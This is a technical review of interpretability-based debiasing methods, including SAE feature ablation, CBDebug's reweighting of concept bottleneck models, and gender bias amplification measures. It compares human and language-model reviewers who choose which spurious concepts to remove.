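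The SAEs with different starting weights probably did worst because they learned overlapping features. If each of the eight SAEs has five features for gender, there are 40 to remove, and a selector limited to 20 leaves half in place even if it makes no mistakes. The number of features to remove can therefore matter as much as the selector's ability to recognise them.

### Specialised autoencoders

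An SAE trained on general text may have no feature for a concept that is rare in that text but common in the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) addressed this by training existing SAEs further on text related to the task. For Bias in Bios, they used five biographies to search a large text collection for similar passages, and trained on 8 million tokens of the results. They then ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M with automatic selection in place of human judgement. The selector ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set.

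| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy (ideal: 50%) | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General SAEs | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, with retraining | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| General SAEs, cut to an eighth of their features | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Specialised SAEs, cut to an eighth of their features | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

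The main result is a rise in worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, but the comparison probably mixes two selectors. All three figures for the general SAEs, and the figures after retraining, are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by hand selection. The 12.5-point gain may therefore come partly from better SAEs and partly from a selector that used gender labels and balanced data. The nearest automatic baseline is the feature skyline (62.9% on the worst group, a doubtful figure), but it removed a fixed number of features instead of the number that worked best.

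The 88.5% is also doubtful. The formula applied earlier to the hand-trimmed classifiers gives a combined accuracy of 86.8% on female professors and male nurses here. Accuracy on the worst group cannot be higher than that, so the gain over 76.0% is at most 10.8 points if the other two figures are right. After retraining, the specialised SAEs were ahead by only half a point.

The rows for the reduced SAEs give better evidence, because their figures for the general SAEs do not come from the earlier paper. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 features of each SAE, an arbitrary cut that removes many useful ones. With the general SAEs, ablation left much of the gender bias in place, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy only to 57.1%. Specialised training after the cut raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8% without retraining and 88.5% with it. Automatic selection evidently works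 much better when the SAE has features for the relevant concepts, and selection by a person presumably does too.

### The 2026 audit

SCR became part of SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. The SAEBench version uses labels instead of an LLM judge to select features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SCR and five other tests and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

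One reason is that SCR scores are noisy. Chanin ran SCR five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed. With ten features ablated, the score averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. If two SAEs were each tested once, their scores would have to differ by about 0.031 before one could be confident that the gap was not due to chance. With 500 features ablated, they would have to differ by 0.086. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each. With five or ten features ablated, a different kind scored highest in each of the three training runs.

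The scores also tended to fall as SAEs trained. Chanin tracked four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. After the first 100 million, the score with ten ablated features fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for one SAE and by 0.033 for another. With 50 or more features ablated, it fell for all four, although the SAEs kept getting better at reconstructing the activations. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose during training, but their SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their final score within the first 20 million. Both findings could be right if scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

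A language model's true features are unknown, so Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. With these, Chanin could rank 35 trained SAEs by how closely their features matched the true ones. The table shows the rank correlation between this measure and the SCR score.

| Features ablated | Correlation with the match to the true features |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | +0.65 |
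| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 features ablated, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. A plausible reason is that a good SAE represents the spurious signal with a few features, so most of the 500 are unrelated to it and some carry the intended signal. A worse SAE may spread the spurious signal over many features, so removing hundreds of them helps more. Even with ten features ablated, an SAE given the exact true directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation at ten features ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on variants of the artificial data, although Chanin trained only five SAEs on each variant.

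### A poor ranking is compatible with successful debiasing

Despite these results, the audit's own controls suggest that automated trimming debiases classifiers to some extent, because ablating a working SAE's features removed more bias than ablating meaningless directions. On a reduced version of the benchmark, a real Gemma SAE scored 0.208 with ten ablated features. The score fell to −0.002 when Chanin shuffled the directions of the SAE's features, so that each was active on the right texts but pointed the wrong way. An SAE with random weights also scored −0.002.

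In the full benchmark, the same SAE closed 29% of the gap with 10 features ablated, 41% with 50 and 30% with 500. These scores are close to the 30% that Marks and colleagues achieved on Gemma with 43 features chosen by hand. The experiments used different SAEs, layers and classification tasks, so they can't show which selector is better, but they give no sign that automatic selection is much worse on this model.

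The noise matters more for ranking SAEs than for making a classifier less biased. A difference of 0.02 between two SAEs may be chance, but the difference between 0.29 and zero is far too large for that. A developer who wants a less biased classifier can use whichever SAE works for that classifier, even if it would rank poorly on other tasks. The fall from 41% to 30% is a more practical concern, since it shows that removing too many features can undo part of the benefit. Chanin tested only label-based selection, so the audit doesn't measure how well an LLM judge chooses.

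### Penalising the use of rejected features

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to train better classifiers rather than to test SAEs. Its SAE has 65,536 features, too many for people to review. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini summarises the ten pieces of text that activate it most, checks the summary in a separate conversation, and rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". People write the rubric for these ratings, so they still decide what the task is about.

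The method subtracts the rejected features from each embedding and trains a linear classifier on the result, with a penalty for using directions similar to the rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(y, f(x_+)\big) + \beta\,\lVert \theta W_- \rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_+$ the embedding after subtraction, $\theta$ the classifier's weights, $W_-$ the matrix of rejected directions, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

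The penalty can also reduce a classifier's reliance on features that the judge missed. Suppose the judge rejects a feature for "she" with direction $(1, 0)$ but misses one for "her" with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. A classifier that relies entirely on "her" has weights of $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their dot product with the rejected direction is 0.8, so the penalty pushes the classifier away from "her" too. But a feature with direction $(0, 1)$ is not penalised, even if it strongly predicts gender, because the penalty depends on the angle between directions and not on how often the features occur together.

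Wu and colleagues tried the method on embeddings from the language model Mistral-7B. The tasks were to detect toxic requests to a chatbot, to predict which of two chatbot conversations people prefer, and to tell pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in doctor-patient conversations. The scores are F1, in percent.

| | Toxic requests | Preferred conversations | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
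| Standard training with early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best conventional regularisation method | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Rejected features subtracted, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Rejected features subtracted, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Subtraction alone gave little or no improvement, whereas in SHIFT, ablation achieved most of the gain on Pythia. This is possibly because the SAE reproduced the embeddings less faithfully. Its normalised reconstruction error was 0.23–0.34 on the three tasks, compared with 1–15% of the variance for Marks and colleagues, and the classifier can still learn from information in the error. The penalty acts on the classifier's weights, so it also discourages the classifier from using any part of the error that lies along a rejected direction.

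The gain on toxic requests is large, even though the classifier was trained on one collection of conversations and tested on another. The diagnosis result is less certain because that dataset has only 529 conversations and the score had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across random seeds.

It's harder to say how much the judge contributed. In the main text, Wu and colleagues count features rated "Probably" among those they rejected, but in the appendix they don't. Some of the ratings are also debatable. In the task about preferred conversations, one feature responded to the names of a Japanese mayonnaise, a video game and Tina Turner's autobiography. GPT-4o-mini described it as references to diverse cultural items and rated it relevant to helpfulness, but a person might have seen it as a feature for names and titles and rejected it.

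Wu and colleagues tested the method without the penalty and without further training of the SAE, but not with random or human choices in place of the judge's. The penalty might therefore help partly by limiting the classifier's weights, regardless of what the rejected features mean. On the preferred conversations, a conventional method that ignores meaning scored within a point of the full method (71.5 against 72.4). On toxic requests the difference was 5.6 points, so the judge's choices could have mattered more there.

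## A direct comparison: the same models edited by people and by a language model

The studies described so far tested people and language models on different classifiers, so their results are hard to compare. In September 2025, Enouen and Galhotra had six graduate students and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo reject concepts from the same concept bottleneck models. A method called CBDebug (Concept Bottleneck Debugger) then corrected the models in the same way in both cases.

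### From rejected concepts to a retrained model

Plain retraining on skewed data lets other background concepts replace the rejected ones. CBDebug tries to prevent this by changing the data. A CBM computes a score for every concept on every training image, so once a reviewer rejects "beach", the existing "beach" scores indicate which birds are on a beach. Nobody has to label the images. The method has five steps:

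1. Remove the rejected concepts by setting their weights to zero.
2. Label every training image with its scores for those concepts.
3. Reweight the images so that these scores no longer predict the class.
4. Augment images with low weights by mixing in pictures of rejected concepts.
5. Retrain on the result. In a post-hoc CBM, this changes only the final linear layer. In PIP-Net, the part-prototype network used in the hip X-ray study, it changes the whole network.

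The second step allows the use of methods that need labels for the spurious feature. For example, in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) used such labels to discourage a classifier from relying on a known shortcut, and found that it generalised better when the data changed. But CBDebug estimates these labels from concept scores, so they are no better than those scores.

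### Permutation weighting

The third step of CBDebug uses *permutation weighting*, a method developed for observational studies and described in *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019). If doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, for instance, the method weights the patients so that age no longer predicts who got the drug. CBDebug likewise weights examples so that the scores for the rejected concepts no longer predict the class label.

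The method starts with a table that lists each image's label $y$ and concept scores $v$. It makes a copy of the table and shuffles the labels, which breaks any connection between labels and scores. It then trains a classifier to tell which rows come from the shuffled copy. If $\eta(y,v)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "shuffled", the weight of an image is

$$u = \frac{\eta(y,v)}{1-\eta(y,v)}.$$

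For a perfect classifier, this equals

$$u = \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)},$$

which compares how common a combination would be if label and concept were unrelated with how common it really is. Rare combinations get large weights.

Suppose that half of the birds are waterbirds and that the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Then the weights are:

| Combination | Share of the data | Share after shuffling | $\eta$ | Weight |
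| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 25% | 0.91 | 10 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 25% | 0.91 | 10 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Each mismatched image now counts as much as 19 matched ones. All four combinations of bird and background have the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

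CBDebug's weights on the real Waterbirds data are less extreme. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights from one randomly selected student's choices. The table compares these averages with the exact weights, calculated from the true backgrounds.

| Group | Training images | Exact weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
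| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

Before weighting, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are over water. With the exact weights, both figures would be 26%. With CBDebug's weights, they are about 61% and 12%, so the background still predicts the bird, but less strongly. One likely reason is that a score for "lake" imperfectly measures whether the picture contains water.

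The small number of mismatched images also matters. To avoid weighting images that the classifier has already seen, CBDebug splits the data into five parts, trains on four and computes weights for the fifth. With ten parts, each classifier sees more of the data, and the average weight of waterbirds on land rises from 7.1 to 8.3. CBDebug also averages the weights over five shuffles, which makes them less variable, but as *Balancing Partition Forest for Causal Weighting* (2026) points out, every additional shuffle means fitting more classifiers.

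Arbour and colleagues assume that every treatment is possible for every kind of patient. The equivalent assumption here is that waterbirds sometimes appear on land. If they never do, there are no such images to give more weight to. Reweighting therefore needs some images where the bird and background don't follow the usual pairing, but it can use the concept scores instead of background labels.

### Augmentation

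If a few images have very large weights, training can become unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the common images, choosing each with probability

$$p_{\text{aug}} = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is 2 on most datasets, and a higher value means fewer altered images. If every Waterbirds image had the average weight of its group, CBDebug would alter all the waterbirds on water, 85% of the landbirds on land, 42% of the landbirds on water and none of the waterbirds on land.

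For a post-hoc CBM, CBDebug makes the altered image by blending 75% of the original with 25% of a generated picture of a rejected concept. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo, which weakens the link between waterbirds and water. But CBDebug picks the concept at random, so the overlay could also be the sea. For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes in patches from training images that strongly activate the rejected prototypes.

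### Who chose, and under which instructions

Enouen and Galhotra trained PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds and MetaShift, with three random seeds for each combination. Each student edited one model of each type on each dataset, so two students worked on each trained model. For PIP-Net, the students looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each prototype. For the post-hoc CBM, they read the names of all the concepts the model used, usually 10 to 30.

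GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, was used only on the post-hoc CBMs because it cannot process images. It classified each concept as spurious or not, with a setting that makes its answers deterministic.

The students and GPT-3.5-turbo had different instructions. The students read about a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, and learned that the concept list included some possibly spurious concepts. They had to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant or non-causal. GPT-3.5-turbo got a definition of a spurious concept as one that is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of bias in the dataset. Its prompt also gave background scenery as an example, which is enough to decide most of the cases in Waterbirds.

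Two students who reviewed the same post-hoc CBM often disagreed. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more concepts than the students did on average, which may be partly due to the definition it was given. In the earlier experiment on abusive language, a stricter rule for what counts as irrelevant also led to more rejections and a different result. The comparison would have been fairer if the students had used GPT-3.5-turbo's definition, or if the model had used the students' instructions.

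### Results by selector

The table shows worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc CBMs, in percent. The spreads are standard deviations over the six student sessions, or over the three trained models for GPT-3.5-turbo and the unedited model.

| | Waterbirds: students | Waterbirds: GPT-3.5-turbo | MetaShift: students | MetaShift: GPT-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
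| Removal alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 79.6 ± 12.7 |
| Plain retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 2.2 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 84.4 ± 4.8 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |

With CBDebug, GPT-3.5-turbo's choices did 6.4 points better than the students' on Waterbirds and 1.8 points worse on MetaShift. Either difference could be due to chance. If the sessions are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's lead runs from −11 to +24 points on Waterbirds and from −8 to +4 on MetaShift.

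These intervals are also too wide to show that the two selectors are equally good. A real 15-point advantage for GPT-3.5-turbo on Waterbirds would fit the data. Some trained models may be easier to repair than others, and the published averages hide any such differences. Comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with the two students who worked on the same model would remove that source of variation.

Much of the students' 16.2-point spread on Waterbirds could come from differences between the models and their lists of concepts, rather than from some students choosing badly. Reweighting alone had a spread of 15.8 points with GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, where only the model and its list of concepts varied.

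On Waterbirds, the retraining method made more difference than who chose the concepts. CBDebug did 18.7 points better than plain retraining with the students' choices and 20.3 points better with GPT-3.5-turbo's, and both gains are about three times the gap between the selectors. Most of the gain comes from the reweighting. On Waterbirds, augmentation alone did worse than plain retraining with either selector, and adding it to the reweighting slightly lowered the average result. On MetaShift, the combination did best.

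These are still poor classifiers. The standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 60.0% accuracy on its worst group without any correction. The post-hoc CBM reached about the same after CBDebug, so a developer who cared only about robustness would have started with a different model.

The experiment also has no selector that rejects concepts at random. Reweighting might produce some of CBDebug's gain even with random rejections. In skewed data, many concepts correlate with the background, including some that describe the bird, so rejecting almost any set of concepts could give extra weight to some mismatched images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a comparable random control. Its method generates altered images, and a "teacher" decides which to add to the training data. The teacher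 can be a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, a person, a program given the location of the relevant part of the image, or a coin flip. The coin flip shows how much of the improvement comes from the extra images alone.

### Why removal alone can ruin a small model

Without retraining, the edits made the post-hoc CBMs worse on average, whoever had chosen the concepts. On Waterbirds, GPT-3.5-turbo's choices left the worst group at 2.5%. PIP-Net, which only the students edited, did not have this problem. Its worst-group accuracies were:

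| PIP-Net, edited by students | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal alone | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Plain retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 prototypes, so many remain after a reviewer rejects the backgrounds. The post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 concepts, and its sparsity penalty is likely to leave out the useful ones. For example, "sea" and "duck-like body" both indicate a waterbird, but once the model uses "sea", "duck-like body" adds little accuracy on the training data, and the penalty can push its weight to zero. If a reviewer later rejects "sea", the model loses its main evidence for waterbirds and has nothing to replace it with.

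Enouen and Galhotra's example fits this account. Before the edit, the top five concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After CBDebug, the top five included "duck-like body" and none of the three places. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the general problem as a concept set that is incomplete or whose concepts are entangled.

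The account would also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than the students on Waterbirds after removal alone but slightly better after retraining. It rejected more concepts, which left the classifier with fewer to use. Retraining can make up for that loss, and a thorough reviewer may then have an advantage. However, the pattern doesn't appear on MetaShift, and on Waterbirds it could be due to chance.

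The two architectures also differ in more than their number of concepts. PIP-Net learns its own prototypes from the images, while the post-hoc CBM uses a fixed list of names on top of a frozen network. PIP-Net's gains from removal, 2.5 and 2.6 points, are also about as large as the spreads. A better test would train several post-hoc CBMs with sparsity penalties of different strengths and reject the same concepts in each.

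### Concepts that no reviewer saw

Plain retraining replaces the concepts removed from a small model, but often with the wrong ones. On MetaShift, one model had used "bookcase" as evidence for cats. After removal and plain retraining, "bedroom" appeared among its main concepts instead. The reviewers probably never had the chance to reject "bedroom", because they saw only the concepts the model used at the time, while retraining could draw on a bank of a few hundred.

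The reweighting helps most when retraining would otherwise replace a rejected concept with a related one. Photographs with high "bookcase" or "bedroom" scores are usually taken indoors, so weights that remove the link between "bookcase" and cats also weaken the link between "bedroom" and cats, even though nobody rejected "bedroom". A second round of review could also catch such replacements, but it would take more work, and the next retraining could introduce others.

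Relying on the weights makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects "hooked seabird beak". Pruning would remove only that concept, and other concepts could still describe the beak. CBDebug would also weight the images so that beak shape no longer predicted the class, and the retrained model would be less likely to use any concept related to beaks.

### CelebA and skin lesions

Because a language model costs little to run, Enouen and Galhotra could add two datasets without student participants, CelebA (hair colour) and ISIC (skin lesions). All figures are for the post-hoc CBM.

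| GPT-3.5-turbo as selector | CelebA: average accuracy | CelebA: worst group | ISIC: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Removal alone | 19.9 ± 9.1 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Plain retraining | 79.9 ± 0.9 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 73.9 ± 5.4 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 71.5 ± 6.2 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
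| CBDebug | 68.7 ± 4.1 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points, the largest gain in the study, but average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a feature that predicts the label in most of the data. But reweighting alone did as well on the worst group and lost only 2.3 points of average accuracy, so the augmentation probably caused part of CBDebug's loss.

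After removal alone, the CelebA model was right only 19.9% of the time. Most of the celebrities are not blond, so the edited model must have labeled many of the dark-haired ones blond. The judge had rejected concepts without being able to see how this affected the predictions.

"Male face" and "female face" disappeared from the main concepts for hair colour, as intended, but not all the new concepts were sensible. For dark hair, the model now relied on "granite", "mirror" and "house" as well as "dark color". "Building" was among the main concepts both before the edit and after plain retraining, so GPT-3.5-turbo apparently kept it, even though a building is not an attribute of a person's hair. The definition in the prompt also suited this task poorly, because a male face is a physical attribute of the person in the photograph and a literal reader might have kept it.

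The ISIC results are much weaker. The unedited model scored below chance (50%), presumably because the test data broke the link between artefacts such as rulers and the diagnosis. CBDebug reached 58.0%, but with a spread of 11.6 points over three models, this may be no better than guessing. Augmentation alone lowered AUROC to 18.6%, so far below chance that the model had evidently learned to rely even more on something misleading. Enouen and Galhotra warn that blending generated pictures into medical images can make them unlike real ones, and they used $\gamma = 5$ on ISIC to alter fewer images. The experiment included no dermatologists, so we can't tell whether better choices of concepts would have helped.

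### What yes-or-no feedback leaves out

In CBDebug, a reviewer keeps or rejects each concept for the whole task. This suits Waterbirds, where the background is irrelevant to both classes, but it would suit a task with more classes less well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, by contrast, pruned "dog" only for the class "table". If another class had been a breed of dog, a reviewer using CBDebug would have had to either leave "dog" as a spurious cue for "table" or remove useful evidence for the breed.

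A yes-or-no answer also can't be used to reduce a concept's weight without removing it. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) gives an example of finer feedback, in which a model had misclassified one image of an electric ray, scoring it 1.65 for electric ray and 1.97 for stingray. A language model was shown the concepts that contributed most and asked which weights to change, for which class and by how much. This allows much more precise edits, but changing weights to correct one image could easily cause errors on others, whereas a judgement about a concept's relevance applies to all images.

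PIP-Net's prototypes for cats and dogs separated the animal from its surroundings less cleanly than its prototypes for birds did. If one prototype mixes a cat with the sofa under it, neither students nor a language model can remove the sofa's influence by rejecting that prototype without also removing evidence about the cat.

Enouen and Galhotra argue that experts should be free to keep a technically spurious concept if they know it will still predict the label where the model is used. The students could have done this, but GPT-3.5-turbo could not have without breaking its instructions, because the prompt defined which concepts to reject and did not include where the classifier would be used. A developer could add that information, but would then be making part of the selection.

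### Newer judges

Current language models are much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the closest evidence on how newer ones choose comes from other tasks. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists separately reviewed 723 candidate SAE features for steering a language model's behaviour. The psychologists settled disagreements by discussion and accepted 138 features. Qwen accepted 286, which included 183 that the psychologists had rejected and left out 35 that they had accepted. In the final procedure, Qwen labelled the features first, then a psychologist checked its labels and sent uncertain cases to a panel of three.

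Like GPT-3.5-turbo, Qwen marked more items than people did. If language models tend to mark too many items, a model asked to mark concepts for removal would remove too many, and one asked to mark concepts worth keeping would leave too many in. Asking a model both questions about the same list would be an easy way to check.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares experts and language models as reviewers of concept bottleneck models, but the reviewers correct a model's concept scores on individual pictures of robots rather than remove concepts from the model. These corrections made most of the models more accurate when the concepts were well chosen, but could lower accuracy when an automated method had produced the list of concepts.

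Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model that can process images could review PIP-Net's patches, which would extend the comparison to that architecture. Such a model might also help with features that are hard to name. *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (2026) notes that methods that take concepts from image captions may miss gradual differences, such as a slight shift in colour, and may not work on medical or industrial images. A selector that reads only a list of words, whether a student or GPT-3.5-turbo, cannot reject a feature missing from that list.

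## Fairness experiments: removing gender-related concepts

A waterbird classifier picks up the background through a few easily recognised concepts, such as "lake" and "bamboo", but signs of gender are spread across much more of a photograph. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether a photograph's captions described a man or a woman, then hid parts of the pictures and trained again. The table shows the networks' AUC (the same as AUROC, where chance is 50%) on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

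| What the network could see | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person without the background | 92.7% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

Even three colour values predict gender better than chance, probably because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields. A reviewer who rejects "necktie" and "blouse" therefore removes the clearest signs of gender but leaves many proxies that each predict it only weakly by themselves.

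Some of these proxies are also relevant to the task. For example, "football" is a cue that a person is a man, but it also helps a classifier recognise kicking. Meister and colleagues consider it largely infeasible to remove all such cues, partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) shows the trade-off for occupations. Switching off attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of an image) that carried gender information raised CLIP's accuracy on doctors by 7.6 points. Its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the heads that had made it label female doctors as nurses had also helped it recognise nurses. Across the 19 classes with significant gender bias, average accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

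### Leakage and bias amplification

One way to measure gender bias is to ask how much a model's answers reveal about gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, train a separate classifier, the *attacker*, to guess the gender of the person in each image without seeing the image. *Dataset leakage*, $\lambda_D$, is the attacker's accuracy when it sees only the true labels, such as "cooking". *Model leakage*, $\lambda_M$, is its accuracy when it sees only the model's predictions. (Leakage from a concept's score, by contrast, concerns information inside the model.)

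*Bias amplification* is the difference between the two at the same level of performance:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a).$$

Here $a$ is the model's F1 score. To compute $\lambda_D(a)$, Wang and colleagues randomly change true labels until they are only as accurate as the model's predictions, then measure how much the changed labels still reveal about gender. This adjustment matters because random mistakes weaken the link between label and gender.

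Suppose there are 100 photographs of cooking, 70 of them showing women, and 100 of repairing, 30 of them showing women. An attacker who sees the true labels can guess gender correctly 70% of the time. If a model mislabels 20 random photographs of each activity, its "cooking" predictions contain about 62 women and 38 men, so the attacker is right 62% of the time. If the 40 mistakes are instead 20 male cooks and 20 female repairers, the "cooking" predictions contain 90 women and 10 men, and the attacker is right 90% of the time. Both models are 80% accurate, but the second amplifies bias by 28 points, the difference between 90% and 62%.

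On ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities, Wang and colleagues measured a dataset leakage of 68.3%, or 56.5% after the adjustment. Model leakage was 76.9%, so bias amplification was about 20.5 points. Amplification was still 21.6 points when they balanced the data so that each activity had equal numbers of men and women. They suspect that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, children appear more often with women, so a network that treats children as a sign of cooking will label too many women as cooking. However, the attacker received the model's scores for every activity when measuring model leakage, but only one true label per image when measuring dataset leakage. The scores contain more information, which may account for part of the measured amplification.

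The choice of test images also affects bias scores. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that altering objects in the images changed the measured bias of vision-language models more than altering colour or lighting did.

### Removing concepts from an activity classifier

Tong and colleagues tested whether removing gender-related concepts lowers bias amplification on ImSitu. Their images show men and women about equally often overall, but the more common gender in each activity makes up 61.5% of that activity's images on average. Their CBM gets its concept scores from CLIP.

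Tong and colleagues tried two automatic selectors. For the first, they trained the CBM to predict gender and picked the 50 concepts with the highest weights. For men, the top ten included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", and for women "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a receptionist desk". "Clay" and "a mat" also ranked high for men, which suggests that the weights partly reflect coincidences in the dataset. The second was a language model that rated the concepts in its own list by how strongly they were associated with gender, and the researchers removed the 46 with the highest ratings.

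Neither selection method accounts for whether a concept is necessary for the task. A gender predictor gives "a nurse" a high weight whether or not that concept also helps to recognise an activity, and rating how strongly concepts are associated with gender has the same limitation.

Setting the rejected concepts' scores to zero at test time lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points when the concepts were selected with the gender predictor and by 0.3 points when they were selected with the language model. Each edit reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points. If the starting point was the standard sparse CBM, which had a bias amplification of 8.19%, the edits removed only about 6% and 4% of that amplification, respectively. When Tong and colleagues removed the concepts and retrained the final layer, bias amplification did not fall.

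The difference between the selectors is too small to rank them. Tong and colleagues averaged five measurements but did not report their spread, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments on ImSitu, model leakage had standard deviations of 0.2–0.5 points. Tong and colleagues also did not run a control that removed 50 random concepts, so part of the small reduction may not depend on which concepts the selectors chose.

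Nobody reviewed the concepts by hand. Tong and colleagues argue that examining all 1,976 candidates would take too many resources and would probably introduce human bias, but they measured neither. Participants in the post-hoc CBM study took about 3.4 seconds per listed concept, and at that pace the whole list would take just under two hours. Human bias is plausible, since reviewers could disagree about "nurse" or "football". But the automatic selectors aren't neutral either, because a language model learns its associations from human writing and someone has to decide how many concepts to remove. Better choices might not have helped much, because the remaining concepts still carried information about gender.

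### Why retraining helped SHIFT but not this model

When Marks et al. retrained the classifier after removing concepts with SHIFT, worst-group accuracy rose and gender accuracy stayed close to 50%. In Tong et al.'s ImSitu experiment, retraining after removal undid the small reduction in bias. Both studies retrained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, so the difference in results probably comes from that layer's inputs.

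On ImSitu, an image's concept scores are overlapping measurements of a single CLIP embedding. This version of CLIP produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and the candidate list had almost four times as many concepts before a final filter dropped some. Deleting 50 scores doesn't change the embedding, and the remaining scores may still be enough to reconstruct its gender information.

For example, let $t$ be the evidence for cooking in an embedding and $g$ the evidence for gender. Suppose the concept scores are

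- stove: $t$
- kitchen: $t + 0.2g$
- necktie: $g$

A reviewer sensibly rejects "necktie", but a retrained layer can still recover $g$ exactly from "kitchen" and "stove". "Kitchen" minus "stove" is $0.2g$, so giving them weights of 5 and −5 produces $g$. The sparsity penalty discourages large weights, but with hundreds of concepts, many small weights can have the same effect.

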